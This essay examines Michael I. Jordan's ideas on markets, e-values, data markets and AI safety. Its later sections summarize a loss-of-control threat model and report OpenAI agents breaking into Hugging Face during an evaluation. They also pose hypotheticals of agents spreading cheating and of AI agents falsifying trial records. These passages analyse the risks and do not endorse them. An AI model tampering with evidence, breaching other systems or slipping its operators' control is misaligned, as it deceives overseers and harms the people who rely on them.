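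An e-value behaves like the money held by a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis at fair odds. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks. The more familiar p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the hypothesis is true. It lacks this property, so researchers who keep checking until it looks good get too many false positives. With e-values, a company can examine its results halfway through and then pay for more patients or give up, and a useless drug still brings no expected profit.

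The model assumes that a company knows whether its drug works. Real companies seldom do, and one that sincerely believes in a bad drug will still run the trial. Bates and colleagues reply that companies have a nearly endless supply of abandoned drug candidates they could submit if bluffing were profitable. Their model also leaves out lawsuits, skeptical insurers and damage to a company's reputation, which already discourage bluffing. The FDA does not cap profits, so offering the full menu would require new legal authority.

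A more general objection is that companies do not simply maximize expected profit. The guarantee still holds for a company that dislikes risk, because a bet with no expected profit is even less attractive to it. However, some cautious companies with effective drugs will also stay out. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) studies this version of the game. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) describes related work in which the company is itself unsure about the drug and updates its belief during the trial, while the regulator pays part of the cost.

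Jordan has also used the example of self-driving vehicles, where a regulator decides which ones may go on the road and the manufacturer knows more about their weaknesses. The arithmetic is the same, but the evidence is harder to get. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organization RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Manufacturers also change the software after approval, so vehicles on the road may no longer be running the version that was tested. In the 2025 paper, Jordan uses an easier case, a marketplace that tests suppliers' products with something like a focus group before selling them.

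### A market for personal data

*On Three-Layer Data Markets* (Fallah, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) studies a market in which data is sold, not just used as evidence as in the drug example. Platforms, such as payment companies, provide users with a service and sell data about them to a third party, such as an advertiser. Jordan argues that many platforms earn too little from the service alone, but that users lose privacy through the sale and get nothing new in return.

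The platforms move first, deciding whether to offer the service and how much random noise to add to the data before selling it. More noise means more privacy. The user then chooses which platforms to join, the platforms set their prices, and the buyer decides whose data to buy. Each platform gains from using the data in its service and from selling it, and pays the cost of the service. The user gains from good service but is worse off the more the buyer learns from all the platforms combined. The buyer gains from that information and pays for it.

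Suppose a platform measures the trait the buyer cares about, with some error. If the trait and the error each have variance 1 and the platform adds noise with variance σ², the data reduces the buyer's uncertainty, measured as variance, by a fraction 1/(2 + σ²). That fraction is one half with no added noise and one quarter when σ² = 2.

In the same example, the buyer gains from competition between platforms. One such platform that adds no noise removes 1/2 of the uncertainty and two together remove 2/3, so each adds 1/6 to what the other supplies. In equilibrium, the buyer pays each platform for what its data adds, so it pays for removing 1/3 of the uncertainty when the two together remove 2/3. With ten platforms, it would pay for removing 1/11 when the ten together remove 10/11.

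Fallah and colleagues find that more competition helps the buyer and raises total welfare, but does not necessarily help the user. When the data is valuable enough for every platform to enter, a user who cares about privacy is no better off than if there were no platforms. When the data is less valuable, only platforms with low costs offer a service.

This is less encouraging than the account Jordan gives in interviews. On Machine Learning Street Talk, he describes platforms competing to offer stronger privacy, which attracts more users and so improves the service. Platforms in the model do have an incentive to offer stronger privacy, but the user doesn't keep the benefit. A designer who maximizes total welfare also has to decide how to divide it, because the total can rise while one side gets nothing.

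Fallah and colleagues then compare regulations by how well off they leave the user. A ban on selling data is best only if every platform can cover its costs without selling. The user then gets every service and loses no privacy to buyers. If some platforms depend on data sales, a ban drives them out, and a rule requiring a minimum amount of noise is better for the user, particularly when buyers value the data highly. Banning sales by low-cost platforms and requiring minimum noise from the others is better still, although Fallah and colleagues admit this could be hard to implement. They cite a study by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues that found the number of new apps fell by half after the European Union's privacy law took effect.

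These results assume that the user knows how much noise each platform adds and understands what it means, which few people do in practice. They also assume that data from different platforms are substitutes, so each data set is worth less to a buyer who has the others. But two data sets can be worth more together than separately, as when one contains names and the other contains locations. The model also has only one user, so it leaves out how one person's data can reveal things about their friends.

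When asked about regulation, Jordan replies that lawmakers can use models like this to see what each rule would do to the equilibrium, and then choose the rule that leads to higher social welfare. But in an October 2026 interview with Arthur Cerf for the newspaper Libération, *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (2026), he called AI companies' own requests for regulation "theater" and said the firms wanted to control how governments regulate them.

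### Musicians and brands

Jordan's main working example is United Masters, a music company. According to his 2025 paper, he sits on its board and consulted on the design of its market. In 2026 he described himself as a scientific adviser.

The market uses one recommendation system to match musicians' songs to listeners and another to match them to brands that need music for an advertisement or a video. A brand pays the artist when it uses a song. Other brands can see how the audience reacts and approach the artist themselves. Jordan argues that an ordinary streaming service stands between the artist and the audience and has little reason to pass money on. United Masters has signed more than 1.5 million musicians, and its customers include the National Basketball Association.

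Jordan writes that the system "has created jobs", but he gives no figures for income. There seems to be no independent study of what the company's artists earn, and the number of sign-ups does not show how many artists get a brand deal. Earnings in music are usually very unequal. The UK's competition authority found in 2022 that the top 0.4% of artists accounted for over 60% of streams. Brands looking for a large audience may well choose the same few artists.

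The authority's findings also bear on Jordan's criticism of Spotify, which he calls close to a monopoly and suspects of paying artists less than a competitive market would. The authority concluded that neither the record labels nor the streaming services were making large excess profits, so more competition would probably not raise musicians' pay much. Jordan hopes that artists will leave for better services. He concedes that some platforms become monopolies quickly, and leaves economists to work out whether the remedy is regulation or a better market. He told Thriving on Overload that he worried about money, power and data all flowing to a few people, as in the age of the robber barons.

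### Paying the people who supply the data

Under an unwritten bargain, websites let search engines copy their pages and got visitors in return. Jordan argues that an LLM breaks this bargain because it answers the question itself, so the reader never reaches the source. In his Scaling Theory interview, he said AI summaries had weakened the incentive to write for Wikipedia.

Some evidence suggests that people leave Wikipedia where a chatbot offers much the same thing. Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, compared articles that resemble what ChatGPT would write with articles that don't. Among newly created, popular articles, both editing and views fell more for the similar ones after ChatGPT's launch. Wikipedia's supporters are also worried, and Open Future's *Wikimedia the commons and the new Ai knowledge loop* (2026) includes a warning that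 AI is the greatest challenge the free-knowledge movement has faced in its 25 years.

It is less clear that a market would help Wikipedia. Its editors are volunteers who work for recognition, enjoyment or a cause, and payment could drive some of them away. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, already sells companies fast access to its content, and in January 2026 it named Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among its customers. That money supports the site but does not go to the editors.

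Pricing each contribution is also difficult. In the example with ten platforms, each seller is paid for removing only 1/110 of the buyer's uncertainty, although together they remove almost all of it. An LLM learns from millions of writers whose work overlaps in the same way, so each one adds almost nothing even though the whole collection is very valuable. Writers could bargain as a group, but someone would then have to divide the proceeds.

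The payments so far have mostly avoided this problem. Jordan welcomed the news that Anthropic was paying for data, but the company's largest known payment settled a lawsuit. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, for books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that the training itself was fair use, so the price reflects the piracy and is a poor measure of a book's value for training a model. In July 2025 the internet company Cloudflare began testing a system that lets websites charge AI companies a fixed price for each page their programs collect. This is closer to a market, but the price does not depend on how useful the page is.

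Payment also gives people a reason to supply bad data, since a seller paid by the page can generate pages by machine. Jordan suggests that prediction-powered inference could discourage this, because suppliers have less to gain from biased data if they know the buyer will check it against trusted measurements.

Researchers have also begun to test markets in which AI agents trade. In November 2025 a Microsoft team released Magentic Marketplace, a simulated economy in which customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents. The customers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better product. A menu of contracts works only if the follower compares the options, and these agents often did not. The models are now a year old, though, and newer ones may choose more carefully.

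Jordan agrees that economists have relied too heavily on the assumption that people behave rationally. He would replace it with data on what people actually choose, which brings some of behavioral economics into the model automatically. He thinks Silicon Valley makes the opposite mistake of assuming that enough data makes economic theory unnecessary. Neither approach fully solves the designer's problem, because a new mechanism changes the incentives, and the data describe how people behaved under the old ones. To find out how drivers respond to a toll on the fast road, a city would probably have to charge one for a while.

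## The case against imitating human minds, tested against AI in 2026

Jordan objects to making a humanlike mind the main goal of information technology in the hope that it will then solve everyone's other problems. He does not object to studying the brain, and in his 2019 rejoinder he called brain science and human-imitative AI equally grand and worthy challenges. The table restates his four main arguments as premises and conclusions.

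| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | A good transport system depends on how vehicles coordinate. A machine that drives like a person does not supply that coordination. | Imitating people is not enough to build II. |
| Necessity | Engineers built chemical factories without first building an artificial chemist. II is a similar kind of project. | II does not have to wait for a humanlike machine. |
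| Evolution | Humans did not evolve to make decisions for a whole society. A copy of a human mind would inherit its limits. | The human mind is a poor model for such decisions. |
| Culture | An LLM draws on the writing of a vast number of people. Cultures also store stories, opinions and abstractions. | An LLM is as much like a culture as like a person. |

The route-app arithmetic supports Jordan's argument that imitating human minds is not sufficient for building intelligent infrastructure. If a thousand flawless robot drivers each chose the faster road, their trips would still settle at 30 minutes, while coordination could cut the average to 26 minutes.

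The necessity argument shows that engineers can start on II now, but not that a humanlike machine would be a slow or wasteful way to build it. The founders of chemical engineering had no prospect of an artificial chemist. If they could have hired a tireless one for a few dollars an hour, they would probably have asked it to help design the factory. Whether human-imitative AI is the worse goal therefore depends partly on how soon it can succeed, and in 2018 Jordan thought success was very far off.

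The evolution argument has a similar gap, because builders might correct the flaws a machine inherits from people and scale it up to problems no person could handle. Jordan considered this reply in his 2018 essay and called it science fiction.

As for culture, Jordan writes that an LLM seems like a person partly because it turns what its many contributors agree on into useful abstractions. The comparison with a culture suits a model that answers questions, but it suits an agent less well. An agent is a model that works through a task using tools such as a web browser, taking steps toward a goal and trying another route when one fails, much as an individual does.

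### Replies from 2019

Brendan McCord, who had worked on the US Defense Department's AI strategy, responded to the essay by saying that it is hard to imagine any intelligence other than the brain's that could guide researchers. Jordan offered markets as an example. McCord's point still partly holds, because markets have always relied on the brains of buyers and sellers. Jordan granted this, but thought that many of their decisions require little human thought and that simple programs could make them.

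McCord also thought Jordan contradicted himself by denying a revolution while describing revolutionary change. Jordan replied that cheap data, rented computing power and better analysis are revolutionary forces, but that nobody has solved the problems they create.

Andrew Lo, a financial economist at MIT, wanted researchers to model human frailties so they could design software to improve people's decisions. Jordan called this intelligence augmentation by another name, or "stupidity mitigation", and doubted that modeling a weakness is the best way to avoid it. He has since used Lo's approach himself. His 2025 explanation of why mice divide themselves between two food sources cites a 2011 paper by Lo and Thomas Brennan, which treats apparently irrational behavior as a product of evolution.

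In *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan's article "Artificial Intelligence"*, the Harvard computer scientist Barbara Grosz (2019) agreed that the field needed an engineering discipline, but thought Jordan's essay lacked an important historical lesson and a crucial dimension of the engineering challenge. The journal printed her commentary as "The AI Revolution Needs Expertise in People, Publics and Societies". Jordan read it as reviving an old quarrel between AI and human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. He took neither side, because neither had shown much interest in the statistics and optimization behind recent progress.

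### Forecasts and their record

In 2019, Jordan's critics could not point to a machine that reasoned well. He wrote that high-level reasoning remained elusive, and that for the foreseeable future computers would not match people at reasoning abstractly about real-world situations. Progress in AI has since made both claims outdated, most visibly in mathematics.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and guessed that the number grows barely faster than n. Quanta Magazine reports that on May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced a counterexample found by an internal model using ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Human mathematicians improved on it substantially within weeks.

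An OpenAI model then solved ten more significant open problems, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*. One concerned a game for two players who share quantum-entangled particles but cannot talk. If they cannot be sure of winning once, their chance of winning n simultaneous copies shrinks exponentially as n grows. Henry Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, wrote that he had spent a couple of years on this problem in graduate school. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success.

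Mowshowitz's list of the ten also includes the closest vector problem, which is to find the point of a regular many-dimensional grid nearest to a given target. The model proved that even finding a point within a certain multiple of the shortest distance is computationally hard, where the multiple grows as a power of the number of dimensions. The result matters to cryptographers because problems on such grids underlie encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

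Jordan's forecasts seem to have failed because he expected that people would have to understand thought first. In 2019 he argued that science was far from understanding thought, and in 2025 he told Thriving on Overload that people still do not really understand human intelligence. Both points may be true, but OpenAI did not need a theory of thought to get the proofs. Jordan's own history of engineering includes a similar case, in which chemists used reactions long before they could explain them.

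Some of his other forecasts were more accurate. In the rejoinder he predicted a public relations spectacle over the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass as human in conversation, and proposed retiring the test because it rewards fakery. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Jordan now accepts that LLMs have in some ways solved the old AI problem, if that problem means only the Turing test. He also expects that most people will not want an assistant that is always whispering advice. There is demand for chatbots, however, and OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users.

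The failed forecasts weaken the argument that imitating human minds is a distraction, because that argument assumed success was far off. But they do not affect the sufficiency argument, since a machine's ability to prove theorems does not solve the problem of coordinating drivers.

### The edge of knowledge

Jordan said on Machine Learning Street Talk that scientists want answers at the edge of knowledge, where large models will be "most poor and most highly biased". The interview came out on May 21, 2026, one day after OpenAI announced the Erdős result.

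This no longer holds as a claim about all research, but Jordan was discussing AlphaFold's errors on new statistical questions, where the answer is an estimate. A computer can check a proof but not such an estimate. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a correct proof on each independent attempt. In 5,000 attempts, it has a 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3% chance of finding at least one, and a checker can reject the incorrect ones. Asking a biased model for the same estimate 5,000 times reproduces the bias.

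Jordan drew a related distinction in 2019. He liked the statistician David Donoho's phrase "recycled intelligence" for systems that learn from examples with known answers. He contrasted them with AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go that tried vast numbers of moves in a simulator and kept what worked. A proof checker can give an AI model working on mathematics the same sort of feedback.

AI research is a harder test. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) points out that agents now make progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, but that much research is more open-ended. In two case studies, agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

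These tests were small, and companies have since replaced the models tested. The results are relevant to Jordan's remark that recursive self-improvement, the idea of AI building better AI, "just feels like a metaphor". The leading laboratories use the term to mean something concrete, handing AI research over to agents. The results suggest that by mid-2026 agents could do much of that work but still struggled to come up with the ideas.

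### Robotaxis and diagnosis

Jordan expected self-driving cars to need something like air-traffic control, but today's robotaxis mostly operate without it. A car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, plans its own path using cameras, radar and laser sensors. It can request advice from a remote worker, but no controller clears its movements in advance. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Waymo was studying its own cars, but the result suggests that replacing drivers one at a time can save many lives before anyone redesigns the roads.

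A power cut that darkened traffic lights across San Francisco on December 20, 2025 then showed what this approach leaves out. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but some sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe. The requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked traffic. Requesting confirmation is sensible for one car but fails when hundreds of cars do it at once. To prevent this, Waymo has to plan for the whole fleet, its staff and the city's power supply.

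In a 2025 preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested MAI-DxO, a system that asks questions and orders tests before naming a disease, on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. At its most accurate setting, it was right 85.5% of the time, while experienced physicians averaged 20%. The physicians had to work without colleagues or textbooks, which inflates the gap, but the system's own score is still strong evidence against Jordan's forecast about reasoning, since diagnosis is reasoning about a real-world situation.

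The experiment is much weaker evidence about a medical system for a whole society. Another language model had the case file and released findings on request. If the original report did not mention a test, that model made up a plausible result. A simulation like this leaves out problems such as a hospital's outdated medication list, a rival clinic that refuses to share its records, or a scanner that differs from the one in the original study.

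A capable model might still help with those problems. For every patient, a diagnostic model could look up the original study and check the machine's resolution, as Jordan did at the ultrasound clinic. It could do so only if the clinic recorded the resolution and gave the model access to it, so the model and the infrastructure would each make the other more useful.

### Superintelligence and the Hugging Face break-in

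In his interview with Cerf, Jordan called superintelligence a science-fiction term. He thinks society sometimes needs to discuss far-fetched ideas, but that this one does harm when it dominates public debate. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, is among those who warn of an existential threat. In Jordan's summary, Hinton reasons that scientists have figured out how the brain works, that they can reproduce it in silicon and copy it at will, that the copies can combine what they learn, and that exponential growth leads to superintelligence. Jordan finds none of these steps credible.

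That is too sweeping. Companies already train large models by running many copies on different data and combining the corrections. Since 2023 Hinton has also argued that digital models may learn better than brains do, so his warning does not depend on the models faithfully copying brains. It is much less certain that shared learning would lead to runaway growth.

Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, made a fuller case with colleagues in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in 2024. They start from the fact that companies are building systems that pursue goals autonomously. Nobody knows how to make sure those goals match what the designers intended. A capable system with the wrong goals could gain people's trust, acquire money and computing power, and exploit flaws in the software behind banks or supply chains. By the time people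 noticed, they might be unable to stop it.

The argument that humans could lose control of AI depends on whether systems will become capable enough to resist correction before engineers learn to control their goals. It does not require the systems to be conscious or malicious, unlike the idea Jordan mocks, that agents have become self-aware and want to destroy humans.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Jordan blamed bad engineering, saying OpenAI had let the agents do whatever they wanted and encouraged the behavior. He said chemical engineers would never have allowed explosions just to see how bad things could get.

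Chemical engineers do set off explosions to measure them, for example by igniting combustible dust inside a sealed steel sphere. That test is safe because the sphere contains the explosion, but OpenAI's containment failed.

Jordan is right that this break-in was an engineering failure and not a sign of a wish to harm people. It also fits part of the argument in *Science*, because agents exploited weaknesses in another company's systems on their own. But a single break-in does not show that people would lose control of a more capable system.

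Much of the interview is about motives. Jordan describes young employees who resign over AI risk as naive and keen to look virtuous, and says they already have stock options. He suspects that companies preparing to go public want to be able to excuse missed targets by telling shareholders they were busy saving humanity. He says Hinton has never created a company offering real services, but calls Bengio "a little different" because Bengio works directly on safety.

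Some of this may be true, but a person with stock options can still be right about a risk. Some of the people giving the warnings also do engineering. Pieter Abbeel and Trevor Darrell, two Berkeley researchers whom Jordan thanked for comments on his 2019 rejoinder, co-wrote the *Science* paper.

Jordan's concern about the effect on young people is more substantial. On Machine Learning Street Talk, he said that talk of extinction or imminent superintelligence gives people in their twenties the message that nothing is left for them to do. He would rather they worked on health care or transport, and he worries more about the balance between labor and capital than about AI taking over. But he said of the superintelligence scenario, "Whether it's even true or not, it's worth not even thinking about it." Engineers normally want to know whether a system they are responsible for could fail in a way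 that might kill people.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

Jordan's approach to safety is to design the system that surrounds the AI. He told Machine Learning Street Talk that "AI safety" is a buzzword, and that building something nobody understands is acceptable if engineers put the right things around it. People cannot see inside each other's heads either, but they cooperate because each is predictable enough for the others to make plans.

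Jordan credits autopilots for the fall in airliner crashes since he was a child. Collision warnings, more reliable engines, better crew training and decades of accident investigation also deserve credit. Automation has also caused disasters. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manuals. The sensor, the software and the manuals all contributed, which supports Jordan's view that safety depends on the whole system.

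AI agents could also fail as a group. Suppose agents in a large network almost never cheat when they work alone, but each has a 40% chance of copying a neighbor that cheats. A company that tested each agent separately would miss most of the cheating.

A designer could respond by limiting who talks to whom. In this example, a cheater with two honest neighbors would produce 0.8 new cheaters on average, so cheating would tend to die out, while a cheater with three would produce 1.2, so it would tend to spread. Jordan wants engineers to make this kind of calculation, but the limit only works if the designer can enforce it.

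An economist's usual remedy is to make cheating unprofitable, but that can fail if agents are able to tamper with the evidence. Take the $10 million drug trial in which a useless drug has a 1% chance of earning $1 billion, so that the company expects no profit. Now suppose AI agents manage the trial data, and in 5% of the trials that would have failed they alter the records to show success. Nobody at the company has to ask them to. The useless drug then passes with probability

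0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 5.95%,

and the company expects a profit of $49.5 million. The payoff divided by the cost of the trial now averages 5.95 for a useless drug, so it is no longer an e-value and the guarantee fails.

Alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their operators intend, therefore becomes part of Jordan's own engineering problem once capable agents work inside the infrastructure. His modular designs need parts that behave in known ways, and his contracts need participants who follow the rules. The regulator could restore the break-even point by cutting the maximum payoff to about $168 million, but only if it knew that the agents tamper 5% of the time, and someone would have to study the agents to find that out.
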